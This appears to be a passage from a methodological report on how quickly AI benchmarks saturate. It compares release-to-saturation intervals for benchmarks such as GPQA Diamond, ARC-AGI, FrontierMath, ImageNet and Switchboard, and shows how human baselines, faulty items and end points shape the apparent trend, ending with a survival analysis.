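The type of task a benchmark tests may matter as much as its age. Most of the solved benchmarks test common sense, mathematics, general knowledge or reading. Few models had reached 80% on tests of programming or of skills such as using tools and following instructions. The three companies adopted many of these tests after 2023, so the new tests may be unsolved partly because they cover harder kinds of work.

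Another, more basic objection to the 80% rule comes from *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies in which Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue that no single raw score can serve as a universal criterion for saturation. In their view, saturation depends on whether a test still separates a particular group of models under particular conditions. LiveBench would count as unsolved under the 80% rule, with its best models at about 79%, despite its index of 0.99. MMLU-Pro had passed 80% by the end of 2024 but could still distinguish between the leading models in early 2026.

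One advantage of the fixed threshold over the index is that a benchmark that has passed 80% cannot fall back below it. This may explain why the two studies differ mainly on old benchmarks. Their results for recent benchmarks are fairly close. Models had passed 80% on 11 of the 34 benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 (32%), and Akhtar and colleagues found that 43% of benchmarks up to 24 months old were saturated. But models had passed 80% on 16 of the 18 benchmarks from 2023 or earlier (89%), while only 54.5% of the benchmarks over 60 months old had a high saturation index.

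This comparison is rough because the samples differ. Still, if 89% of the oldest benchmarks in the 60-benchmark sample were saturated, a constant yearly chance of saturation would predict 28% saturated at 12 months, which is compatible with the 9 of 21 saturated in the youngest group. The apparent acceleration in that sample therefore depends heavily on old benchmarks whose top scores are still spread out, and much less on new ones that saturated unusually fast.

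## Intervals computed from dated score records for benchmarks released since 2019

A database of dated scores can show when each benchmark became saturated, which the snapshot studies do not. It is also more precise than the yearly charts from the AI Index and Our World in Data. The interval is the number of months from a benchmark's release to the first model that reached a chosen threshold.

### What Epoch AI records

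Epoch AI launched the Benchmarking Hub, its database of benchmark scores, in November 2024. The scores come from three kinds of source. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 tests used in its overall capability index and shows which kind of source each one has. Epoch AI runs some tests itself, including GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath (very hard original mathematics problems) and the hardest problems in MATH. It copies scores for ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam from outside leaderboards. For older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, it relies on scores reported by developers.

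Scores for the same model can differ a lot between these sources. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspects that the test settings differed, though developers often don't publish theirs. The best score on GPQA Diamond rose by almost four points a month in the benchmark's first 13 months, so a ten-point disagreement can shift an interval by two or three months. The disagreements have since become much smaller. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported 96.0% and Epoch AI measured 95.8%.

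Epoch AI's strict marking also affects low scores, because a model gets no credit for a correct answer in the wrong format. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, ten points below random guessing. A starting score from such a model would reflect formatting more than scientific knowledge.

Epoch AI dates each result by the model's release, which puts an old model in the right place on the curve even if nobody tested it until years later. This is why Epoch AI lists Claude 2's score of 35% on GPQA Diamond under July 2023, four months before the benchmark existed. The record can also change retroactively, because a late test of an older model may show that it was already good enough to cross the threshold.

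Our World in Data has built two charts on these records. *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* adds a point whenever a model from a country or region sets a new record there, so the highest line at any date gives the overall best score. Only some of the models saw example questions first. *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* covers the 300 problems in the benchmark's first three difficulty tiers but not the 50 hardest, in Tier 4. Its data date from January 2026, before Epoch AI corrected a large part of the benchmark.

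### GPQA Diamond, step by step

In the GPQA paper, released in November 2023, GPT-4 had the best result on the Diamond questions, at 38.8%. The human baseline is usually the accuracy of the experts who checked the questions, which is 81.3% according to the benchmark tracker LabIndex.

The first score above this baseline was o3's 87.7%, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. That makes the interval 13 months. The public could not use o3 until April 2025, when OpenAI released a version that scored 83.3%. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 84.0%, in March, so the interval is 16 months if only released models count.

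The first qualifying model to reach 90% is Gemini 3 Pro, with 91.9%. The tracker AI Stats dates its preview version to November 18, 2025, which gives an interval of 24 months. CodeSOTA lists the same score under April 2026, and treating that as the date of the achievement would give 29 months.

| Event | Date used | Month | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline passed | Score announced (o3) | December 2024 | 13 months |
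| Human baseline passed | Model released (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | March 2025 | 16 months |
| 90% reached | Model released (Gemini 3 Pro) | November 2025 | 24 months |
| 90% reached | Date on a later leaderboard | April 2026 | 29 months |

A test can also take place before a model's release. LLM Reference's *GPQA*, which copies Epoch AI's results and the start date of each run, lists August 30, 2026 as the start date for GPT-6 Astra. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI released the model on September 3. The four-day gap moves the score into a different month.

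The model's release date is usually the better end point for an interval, because it doesn't depend on when someone tested the model. But it doesn't show what a laboratory could already do before the release. For the benchmarks below, the interval ends in the month when the developer or the benchmark's organizers announced the score.

The best score on GPQA Diamond is now 96.4%, which Epoch AI measured for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The top five models in LLM Reference's list span one percentage point, or about two of the 198 questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* says the company no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. According to LabIndex, Epoch AI estimated that about 8% of the questions, or about 16, may be invalid, but Gemini 4 Argon missed only about seven. Either fewer questions are faulty than estimated, or models often choose the expected answer even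 when the question is flawed.

### Eight benchmarks

The starting scores and human baselines below come from the benchmarks' papers and organizers. The later scores come from developers' reports and public leaderboards. Intervals are in months from release, and the age of the benchmark not yet saturated is as of December 2026.

| Benchmark | Release | Starting score | Human baseline | Baseline passed | 90% reached | Latest best score |
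|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | About 20% (first contest, 2020) | 64% (average person) | December 2024 (61) | December 2025 (73) | 98.5% (November 2026) |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 89.8% (estimate for experts) | December 2023 (39) | December 2023 (39) | 92.3% (September 2024) |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | 90% (olympiad gold medalist) | May 2024 (38) | May 2024 (38) | 97.9% (January 2025) |
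| GSM8K | October 2021 | About 55% | None | Cannot be computed | March 2023 (17) | 97.7% (2024) |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% | 81.3% (experts) | December 2024 (13) | November 2025 (24) | 96.4% (October 2026) |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | At most 2% | None for the full set | Cannot be computed | September 2026, Tier 4 (22) | 97.6%, Tier 4 (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | About 9% | None | Cannot be computed | Unfinished (at least 23) | 65.0%, with tools (September 2026) |
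| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Below 10% | 60% (average person) | February 2026 (11) | July 2026 (16) | 95.8% (November 2026) |

The latest scores for MMLU, MATH and GSM8K are old because developers have mostly stopped reporting them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its competitors on dozens of tests, but not on these three. Newer models may well have scored a little higher.

The five intervals to the human baseline get shorter with each later release: 61, 39, 38, 13 and 11 months. This is the clearest evidence in the tables so far that intervals are shortening, though it comes from five benchmarks with rather different human baselines.

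The intervals to 90% are less orderly and show no clear trend among the five benchmarks released since October 2021. The first three intervals were 73, 39 and 38 months, and the next, for GSM8K, was 17. GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath took longer than GSM8K, ARC-AGI-2 took 16 months, and Humanity's Last Exam has gone at least 23 months without a score of 90%.

Part of the difference between the intervals for GSM8K and MATH, which came out seven months apart, comes from their starting scores. At release, models could solve about 55% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K but only 7% of the competition problems in MATH. To reach 90%, scores had to rise 35 points on GSM8K and 83 points on MATH.

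### The same model after 61 months and after 13

The longest interval to the human baseline, for ARC-AGI-1, and one of the shortest, for GPQA Diamond, both ended in December 2024. That month, OpenAI announced o3's result on GPQA Diamond, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, published o3's scores on ARC-AGI-1, which were 75.7% with limited computing power and 87.5% with far more. The intervals differ by 48 months because ARC-AGI-1 was released 48 months before GPQA Diamond.

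The winning program in the first ARC-AGI-1 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles in 2020, and the record on that set was only 33% by mid-2024. It rose to 55.5% during that year's contest, shortly before o3 outscored the average person. Ott and colleagues would have called this a late burst. Most language models before 2024 answered without working through a problem at length, and they did badly on these puzzles. Once developers trained models to reason before answering, scores rose quickly on both old and new tests.

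A one-time change of this kind can produce a series of falling intervals without any further acceleration, because newer tests came out closer to the change. It cannot explain the interval for ARC-AGI-2, which came out three months after the o3 announcement. Its designers made it hard for reasoning models, but the best commercial models took only 11 months to pass the average person's score.

The ARC-AGI-1 interval also depends on whether unreleased models count. ARC Prize had tested a preview of o3, and the version that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only 53% at its medium setting. If only released models count, the interval is more than 61 months and at most 73, since GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% on its release in December 2025. The same rule would make the MMLU interval 41 months, because Google released Gemini Ultra two months after announcing its score.

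Two of the crossings also relied on many attempts per question. Gemini Ultra's MMLU score used 32 sampled answers per question, but with a single answer and the usual five examples it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. An experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 91.1% on MATH by generating 256 solutions to each problem and using a second model to select one. OpenAI's o1 passed both baselines with single answers in September 2024, scoring 92.3% on MMLU and 94.8% on a 500-problem subset of MATH. If only single answers count, the MATH interval becomes 42 months and the MMLU interval up to 48 months.

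ARC-AGI-1 seems to have reached its practical ceiling. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries at exactly 98.5%, from three companies and dated between June and November 2026, and no entry scores higher.

### Three tests without a human baseline

No one has published a human score for the full GSM8K, FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam tests, so these benchmarks have no date on which a model passed people. A compiler has to use a fixed score instead or leave them out. Leaving them out would remove the only unfinished case in the table and the fastest older case.

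FrontierMath also shows what an unknown ceiling can do to a fixed score. When the benchmark came out, Epoch AI tested six leading models and none solved more than 2% of the problems, at a time when top models exceeded 90% on GSM8K and MATH. (At a competition in 2025, teams of mathematicians solved an average of 19% of a 23-problem sample, but that is too small a selection to serve as a baseline for the whole set.)

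In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath's first three tiers. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The known error rate for these tiers was 43%. If every faulty problem had a wrong answer key, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored 57%. No model could then have reached 90% by answering correctly, so the interval from release to saturation would never have ended. Charts of the earlier scores, such as Our World in Data's, make models look worse at the task than they were.

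OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath, solving 40 of its 41 private problems. The interval to 90% is 22 months from FrontierMath's launch in November 2024, 14 months from July 2025, when Epoch AI added Tier 4, and less than three months from the corrected version. The 22-month figure holds only if a model that solves nearly all of Tier 4 would do at least as well on the easier tiers, which seems very likely. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, which is a reason to prefer results from other developers where they exist. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36 of the same 41 problems, or 87.8%.

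Humanity's Last Exam is the only test in the table on which no model has reached 90%. In OpenAI's September comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest score with tools, 65.0%, and GPT-6 Astra has 57.2%. These scores are not comparable with the 38.3% in the 2026 AI Index if that result was obtained without tools. Progress seems to have slowed, since Claude Fable 5 scored 63.8% in June 2026, only 1.2 points less than its successor in September.

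Errors in the answer key, rather than difficulty, may be limiting scores on Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. If other subjects had similar problems, a score of 90% would be out of reach. Some testers have moved to a different version. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks models on HLE-Diamond, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Scores on that version can't show when the original exam is saturated, so the original's interval may remain open because people stopped reporting scores on it.

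### ARC-AGI-2 and the conditions of the test

ARC-AGI-2 has one of the best-dated score records of any recent benchmark. ARC Prize announced it on March 24, 2025. By early June, the best score among the reasoning models ARC Prize had tested was 8.6%, by Claude Opus 4. ARC Prize reported that in December the best commercial model had 37.6%, and a more expensive system that the company Poetiq built on top of Gemini 3 Pro had 54%.

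The remaining increase took about seven months. *ARC-AGI-2*, a collection of developer-reported scores from There's AI For That, lists 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026 and 85.0% for GPT-5.5 on April 23. ARC Prize's own list has 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and 92.5% for GPT-5.6 on July 9. GPT-6.2 holds the current record of 95.8%.

Models passed the average person's score and the 90% mark five months apart, in the same calendar year. The choice of human baseline affects the crossing date less here than on tests where scores rose more slowly. The best commercial score rose by more than 30 points between December and February, so lowering the baseline from 60% to 50% would hardly change the date. Only the strictest human standard, a score of 100%, makes a large difference. ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two people had solved, so a group of people can solve all of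 them, but no model has reached 100%.

ARC-AGI-2 is used to test commercial models and also in an ARC Prize contest, where programs must run on limited hardware without internet access. In the 2025 contest, the winning team scored 24.03% on the private test set, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The foundation announced the 2026 results on December 4, and Faisal (2026) then reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner scored 91.25%. Measured by contest results, the interval to 90% is about 21 months instead of 16. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the contest's public leaderboard with four modest graphics processors and a twelve-hour limit. He attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than a single advance.

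ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, puts models into unfamiliar games without telling them the rules or the goal. The best score in ARC Prize's list was 7.78% on July 9, 30.16% on July 24 and 99.95% on September 2, the date listed for GPT-6 Astra. The interval from launch to that last score was a little over five months, shorter than any in the table.

OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with its own software, which changed two settings from the standard test. Faisal reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with an adapter that lets it carry its reasoning from one move to the next, and 70.3% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare companies. The best standard score is 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2, so no model has reached 90% under standard conditions more than eight months after the benchmark's release.

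## How start dates, human baselines and end points change the interval

A release-to-saturation interval depends on the choice of start date, target score and end event, and small differences in these choices can change it a great deal. In the extreme case of SuperGLUE, Google's T5 came within 0.9 points of the human baseline after five months, but no model passed it until month 20. If the baseline had been one point lower, the interval would have been five months.

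### When the clock starts

The 24-year interval for Switchboard starts with the first release of the recordings. *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (Godfrey and Holliman, 1993) reports that Texas Instruments collected the calls in 1990 and 1991, that the first release followed in 1992 and 1993, and that a corrected version came out in 1997. Our World in Data's chart begins in 1998, so it can show at most 18 years before Microsoft announced human-level results in October 2016.

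Researchers use the roughly 2,400 Switchboard conversations mainly to train speech systems. Microsoft's announcement in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) relies on a test set from 2000, when the US standards agency NIST used it in an evaluation. Counting from 2000, rather than 1992 or 1998, gives an interval of 16 years, less than MNIST's 18.

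ImageNet's interval shrinks even more. Its photographs were released in 2009, but the usual human baseline was measured on the test set that an annual competition used from 2012 to 2014.

| Benchmark | Start of the clock | Human baseline passed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 1992 (recordings) | October 2016 | 24 years |
| Switchboard | 1998 (earliest year on the chart) | October 2016 | At most 18 years |
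| Switchboard | 2000 (test set) | October 2016 | 16 years |
| ImageNet | 2009 (photographs) | February 2015 | About 6 years |
| ImageNet | 2010 (first competition) | February 2015 | About 5 years |
| ImageNet | 2012 (test set) | February 2015 | 2 to 3 years |

The latest start dates are probably too strict, because researchers don't start over when a benchmark gets new test items. NIST had run a similar speech evaluation in 1997, and the ImageNet competitions of 2010 and 2011 used photographs of the same kind.

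GLUE and most later benchmarks have fewer possible start dates, because their creators published the questions, the scoring rule and the first scores together. Dating old benchmarks by their training data and new ones by their tests therefore adds eight years to the interval for Switchboard, about three for ImageNet and none for GLUE.

### One annotator for ImageNet

In the ImageNet competition, a system names five of 1,000 possible labels for each photograph and makes an error if the official label isn't among them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports results for two people who learned the labels and took the test. One had an error rate of 5.1%, which became the human baseline, and the other had an error rate of 12.0%.

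The first system to beat the human error rate of 5.1%, described in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), had an error rate of 4.94%. The human figure came from one annotator who labeled 1,500 images, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%. The system's lead of 0.16 points is far too small to show that it was better than even this one person. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* states that the result does not mean machine vision is better than human vision in general.

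Other baselines from the same experiment move the crossing by two years in either direction.

| Human baseline | Error rate | First competition result or paper below it | Interval from 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 12.0% | 2013 winner (11.7%) | About 4 years |
| First annotator | 5.1% | February 2015 (4.94%) | About 6 years |
| At least one of the two correct | 2.4% | 2017 winner (2.3%) | About 8 years |

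The 2.4% human error rate comes from only 204 images, five of which both people got wrong. It probably understates human error slightly, since GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had a lower error rate on these images (4.9%) than on the full test (6.7%).

### Rival transcribers for Switchboard

For years, researchers put the human error rate on conversational speech at 4%. When Xiong and colleagues traced this number, they found only a reference to a "personal communication". They then measured the human error rate themselves by adding the test recordings to a batch that a commercial vendor was transcribing for Microsoft. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the result. The transcribers didn't know about the comparison. Their transcripts had an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 5.8% for Microsoft's system. A month earlier, *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition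 System* (2016) had reported 6.2% as the team's best result.

IBM researchers thought 5.9% was rather high for a human error rate. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), they had three transcribers listen to the recordings three or four times each, and a senior colleague check their work. After checking, the transcribers' error rates were 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.6%. IBM used the lowest as its baseline, so its system, at 5.5%, fell short. If it had used the highest, IBM too could have announced that its system had crossed the human baseline. Microsoft's system reached 5.1% in August 2017 (*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, 2017).

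The dispute shifted by ten months the date when systems crossed the human baseline, a small change to a 24-year interval. Using the old 4% baseline would make a bigger difference. The best published result was still 4.3% in 2022, so by that measure the interval had already lasted at least 30 years.

On CallHome, a companion test with calls between friends and relatives, whether a system beat the human baseline depends on which transcribers set it. Microsoft measured an error rate of 11.3% for people and 11.0% for its system. IBM's best transcriber had an error rate of 6.8%, well below the 10.3% of IBM's system. Saon and colleagues attribute the difference between the two human scores mainly to words that Microsoft's transcribers left out.

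Instructions to transcribers probably explain much of this variation. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, bought two grades of transcript from the same company. The "verbatim" grade had an error rate of 4.3% and the "first draft" grade 13.0%, although about 97% of the words in both were correct. The drafts simply omitted more. (They also didn't separate the speakers, which made scoring less reliable.)

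Even reliably passing the human baseline on Switchboard would not have meant that machines could transcribe ordinary speech as well as people. *Is AI at Human Parity Yet?* (Beaver, 2022) cites average error rates of 32% to 59% for commercial speech recognition services on non-native speakers.

### Crowdworkers for GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE had no overall human baseline for its first 13 months, during which the best score rose from 70.0 to 83.9. Nangia and Bowman (2019) then supplied one in *Human vs. Muppet*. They gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then took the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 test items. This produced a score of 87.1, which they call a "conservative estimate".

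Models already outperformed people on three of the nine tasks. One of these is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. BERT had trained on 364,000 examples of this task, and Nangia and Bowman found it hard even to write instructions that matched the official answers.

The remaining gap came from one small task, WNLI, which has 147 test items about what a pronoun refers to. People scored 95.9% on it, while the best overall model scored 65.1%. Without WNLI, that model averaged 86.2 in May 2019, against 85.9 for people. On the other eight tasks together, it therefore passed the human average within 13 months of the benchmark's release, instead of the usual 14.

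Models would have taken longer to pass a stricter human baseline on GLUE. When Nangia and Bowman looked only at items on which all five workers agreed, the human lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. A lead of that size on the whole test would put the human score at about 90.7, above the 88.4 that XLNet reached in mid-2019.

*SuperGLUE* (2019) screened its workers more strictly than GLUE did. GLUE's workers had to answer 65% of the practice examples correctly, while SuperGLUE's had to do at least as well as the median worker in training. This may account for part of SuperGLUE's longer interval. Some of its human scores also come from only 100 test items per task, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023). If people get 90% of 100 items right, the standard error is three points. T5 fell 0.9 points short of the human baseline, which added 15 months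 to the interval, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

These recalculations are possible only because the researchers described how they tested people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. Few recent benchmark papers are that thorough. In the *HumanVQA* audit, only one of the 49 reports with a human baseline gave the screen resolution, a basic detail for a test about images.

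### Three end points on two benchmarks

Scores often keep rising long after a model passes the human baseline. On ImageNet, the best accuracy was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points in 2022, according to Stanford HAI. (This must be accuracy with a single guess, because accuracy with five guesses had reached 95% in 2015.) Even on a test with 100,000 images, a gap below about 0.25 points could be chance, so the best systems of the two years were no longer distinguishable.

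GPQA Diamond is a good language benchmark for comparison because its scores have reliable dates. The table uses its best score so far, 96.4%, as the ceiling, so 90% of the ceiling is 86.8%. ImageNet's ceiling is at most 100%, so GoogLeNet had passed 90% of it by 2014, with a top-five accuracy of 93.3%.

| End event | ImageNet (2009) | GPQA Diamond (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the ceiling | 2014 or earlier (at most 5 years) | December 2024 (13 months) |
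| Human baseline passed | February 2015 (about 6 years) | December 2024 (13 months) |
| Leading systems no longer separable | 2021 (about 12 years) | Late 2025 or earlier (at most about 24 months) |

The last GPQA Diamond date comes from the top five scores that Akhtar and colleagues collected, which were within 5 points of one another. Because the benchmark has only 198 questions, a gap of up to 7 points could be due to chance.

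ImageNet took several times as long as GPQA Diamond by all three measures, but the difference in the last row partly reflects test size. If ImageNet's test had contained 198 images, a gap of up to 4.6 points between two systems could have been due to chance. Nobody could then have distinguished GoogLeNet from the system that beat the human baseline about five months later, and the interval would have been six years or less instead of 12. Many recent expert-written tests are small because each question is expensive, so models' scores on them become statistically indistinguishable early, even if models improve no faster.

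An end point set at a percentage of the ceiling can also come before a model passes the human baseline. XLNet scored 88.4 on GLUE, so the ceiling is at least that high. BERT reached 90% of 88.4 in October 2018, six months after GLUE's release and eight months before a model passed the human baseline. A higher ceiling would make the 90% date later. With a ceiling of 93, for example, it would fall between October 2018 and May 2019.

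### Faulty items and the 90% threshold

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for faulty questions by comparing the answers of dozens of models. If models that do well on the rest of a test tend to miss a question that weaker models get right, the question or its grading may be faulty. For each of nine benchmarks, the researchers had people, in most cases experts in the subject, check the 50 most suspicious questions.

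Stanford HAI misreads this study in its 2026 AI Index, which reports "invalid question rates" ranging from 2% on MMLU's math questions to 42% on GSM8K. The chart's axis is labeled "Precision@50", the share of the 50 flagged questions that reviewers confirmed as faulty. Each question is 2% of the 50, so every percentage should be even, but the chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. The numbers are almost certainly counts. A count of 42 out of 50 would be 84%, the maximum that Truong and colleagues report.

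The 42 confirmed questions make up 4% of the 997 GSM8K questions in the study. An earlier audit by Vendrow and colleagues labeled 88 questions (9%) as ambiguous or marked with a wrong answer, although Truong and colleagues' introduction gives that audit's rate as about 5%. Truong and colleagues' reviewer found 16 more faulty questions. GPT-4 scored 92% in 2023, so 42% of the questions can't have been impossible to get right, since the highest possible score would then have been 58%.

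The effect on a fixed threshold is easy to calculate. If models get no credit for a share *b* of the items, a score of 90% requires an accuracy of

0.9 / (1 − *b*)

on the remaining items. With 5% faulty items, that is 94.7%. With 9%, it is 98.9%, and above 10% the threshold is out of reach. The interval then never ends, as would have happened with the uncorrected version of FrontierMath if all its faulty problems had wrong answer keys.

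A model doesn't lose points for every fault, though, because it may guess what the question's author meant, or the problem may lie in the grading software. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions, and people then checked them. About 30 were faulty, nearly all because the software rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as $7.00 instead of $7. A model graded with better software wouldn't lose those points, so it could pass 90% in its developer's report and fall short of that on a public leaderboard.

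When Faria and colleagues corrected Switchboard's reference transcripts and changed the scoring, about half of the best system's apparent errors disappeared. IBM's record error rate fell from 4.3% to 2.3%, and that of Microsoft's commercial service fell from 8.6% to 4.5%. With a threshold of 5%, Microsoft's service would count as having reached it only after these changes. The best human transcripts had an error rate of 4.3% on the corrected test, so IBM's system was clearly ahead. The linguist who corrected the references could consult the human transcripts but not the machine ones, so any bias should have favored the humans.

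Many of ImageNet's official labels are also uncertain. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators chose another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the images. Many photographs show several objects, so these official labels aren't necessarily wrong, but the ambiguity makes it hard to determine the highest accuracy possible with one guess per image.

Tests made up of questions that models got wrong are especially likely to include faulty items. A mislabeled photograph looks difficult because good models' correct answers are marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, one such test, have a wrong label, although part of the estimate depends on a single annotator. Humanity's Last Exam also excluded questions that leading models could answer, so its long interval to 90% may partly reflect this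 selection.

### Training, prompting and tools

The systems that beat GLUE had trained on its tasks, and their scores depended heavily on how much training data they had. Nangia and Bowman retrained BERT with fewer examples per task.

| Training examples per task | BERT's GLUE score |
|---|---|
| All available | 80.5 |
| At most 5,000 | 75.8 |
| At most 1,000 | 70.7 |
| At most 500 | 68.5 |

BERT seemed to bring GLUE close to saturation within six months, but with 500 examples it scored below the benchmark's starting score of 70.0. People had only 20 examples, so the interval would have been much longer under equal conditions.

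Speech systems had advantages too. Saon and colleagues note that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. Research systems could also use a file marking where each utterance begins and ends. When Faria and colleagues gave Google's commercial service those marks, its error rate fell from 6.4% to 5.1%.

Few-shot prompting removed the task-specific training, which Contextual AI gives as a reason for the flatter curves of the early 2020s. Since then, developers have given models new kinds of help, such as web search, many attempts per question and special software, which can shorten an interval considerably. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model reached 80% in Anthropic's own tests at least three months before any model did with the standard software.

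### Which choices can create or hide a trend

The widest range of intervals from the documented choices above shows how much of the apparent shortening depends on measurement.

| Benchmark | Shortest interval | Usual interval | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 16 years (test set from 2000) | 24 years | At least 30 years (4% human baseline) |
| ImageNet | 1 to 2 years (test set from 2012, second annotator) | About 6 years | About 12 years (loss of separation) |
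| GLUE | 6 months (90% of the lowest possible ceiling) | 14 months | More than 14 months (stricter human baseline) |

Switchboard's interval is much longer than GLUE's under any of these choices. The difference between ImageNet and GLUE is less robust. ImageNet took two to three years and GLUE took 14 months, if both are measured from the release of the test set to the usual human baseline. The interval still falls from ImageNet to GLUE on this measure, but ImageNet took no longer than MMLU, which took 39 months. Measuring ImageNet from 2009 instead makes the interval appear to fall sharply from ImageNet to MMLU.

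Some choices could make the intervals appear to shorten over time because they affect old and new benchmarks differently. Dating only the old benchmarks from the release of their training data lengthens the early intervals. Ending the interval when a benchmark can no longer separate systems shortens the recent intervals if newer tests are smaller. Counting scores achieved with tools or repeated attempts also shortens them if older systems had no comparable help.

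Other choices could hide a real shortening of the interval. A 90% threshold is hard to reach on recent tests with many faulty items. Few-shot prompting made the tests of the early 2020s harder than they would have been for systems trained specifically for them. Using experts as the human baseline also lengthens the interval for newer tests where older ones used crowdworkers.

Differences in human baselines, such as those between Microsoft's and IBM's transcribers or between samples of 100 test items, have no obvious connection to a benchmark's age, so they mostly add noise. This noise matters little when intervals fall from 18 years to one year. But most intervals for the language benchmarks released between 2016 and 2019 are between 9 and 20 months, and changing SuperGLUE's human baseline by one point is enough to move its interval from the longest of these to the shortest.

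## Whether the shortening trend survives selection and unfinished cases

Most benchmarks that models haven't yet saturated are recent, so leaving them out can make intervals seem to shorten even when they don't.

### How unfinished cases create a false trend

Suppose researchers publish one benchmark every January from 2009 to 2025. Benchmarks from odd years saturate after two years and those from even years after eight, so the average time to saturation stays at about five years, with no trend.

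In January 2026 an observer averages the time from release to saturation for all benchmarks that have saturated so far. All ten released up to 2018 have saturated, after five years on average. Of the seven released since then, only those from 2019, 2021 and 2023 have saturated, each after two years. The observer concludes that the time to saturation has fallen from five years to two.

If the four unfinished benchmarks were included at their current ages, the average for the newer group would be 2.7 years. That is still far too low, because a benchmark that has lasted six years so far would be counted as if it had saturated after six.

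The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends, treats a current age as a minimum. At each age when at least one benchmark saturates, it compares the number that saturate, *d*, with the number at risk, *n*. The benchmarks at risk are those that observers have followed to that age without seeing them saturate earlier. The estimated share still unsaturated after age *t* is the product of the shares that got through each step up to *t*:

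S(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

An unfinished benchmark counts as at risk up to its current age and then drops out.

| Releases | Age | At risk | Saturate at this age | Still unsaturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2018 | 2 years | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 2009–2018 | 8 years | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| 2019–2025 | 2 years | 6 | 3 | 50% |

In the newer group, the 2025 benchmark drops out at age one, which leaves six at risk of saturating at age two. Three of them do, so half remain unsaturated, the same share as in the older group, and the false trend disappears. The newer curve ends at six years, the age of the oldest unfinished benchmark, so it can't show what happens later.

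The method assumes that benchmarks drop out for reasons unrelated to how close they are to saturation. But developers often stop reporting a test because its scores are high, and annual reports also drop tests on which models do badly, as the AI Index did with BigCodeBench.

### Survival curves for 19 benchmarks

None of the compilers has published a survival analysis, so the one below is new. It covers 19 benchmarks that have a human baseline and whose release dates and latest known results appear in the earlier comparisons. The event is a model's score crossing the human baseline. Benchmarks where this has not happened are counted only until the date of their latest known result, which is July 2023 for HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard, and late 2025 for GAIA and OSWorld.

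| Release | Months to human-level crossing | Unfinished | Median, finished only | Kaplan–Meier median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2009 | MNIST 216, Switchboard 288 | None | | |
| 2009–2017 | SQuAD 1.1 19, ImageNet about 72 | None | | |
| 2018–2020 | SQuAD 2.0 9, GLUE 14, SuperGLUE 20, MMLU 39, ARC-AGI-1 61, VCR 68 | HellaSwag 50+ | 29.5 | 39 |
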